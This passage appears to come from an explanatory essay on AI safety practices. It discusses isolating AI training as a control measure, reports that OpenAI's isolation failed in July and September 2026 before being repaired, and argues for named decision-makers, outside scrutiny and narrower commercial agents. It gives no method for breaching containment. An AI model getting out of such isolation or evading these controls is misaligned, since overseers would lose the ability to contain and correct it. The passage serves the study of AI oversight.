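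Isolation also fits AI training better than the other methods do, because "no connection to the outside" is an exact requirement, engineers can detect a breach, and stopping training is safe. OpenAI's isolation still failed in July and September 2026. Engineers could find and repair the fault both times, so these failures don't show that isolation is unsuitable. But even a suitable method can fail when a company builds it carelessly or tests it too late.

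Other practices don't depend on how narrow the machine is. A company that makes missiles or chatbots can name the person who decides, pay someone to challenge the argument, give outsiders access and publish what they find. Cotra's complaint is a reason to adopt these practices sooner, since outsiders need evidence to develop better measurements.

Companies can also make their agents narrower. A bank that buys an agent only to match invoices with payments can specify the task, limit the sums and stop the agent safely. The main obstacle is commercial. Customers pay for agents that can do almost anything, so a developer that sells only narrow ones may lose customers to a competitor.
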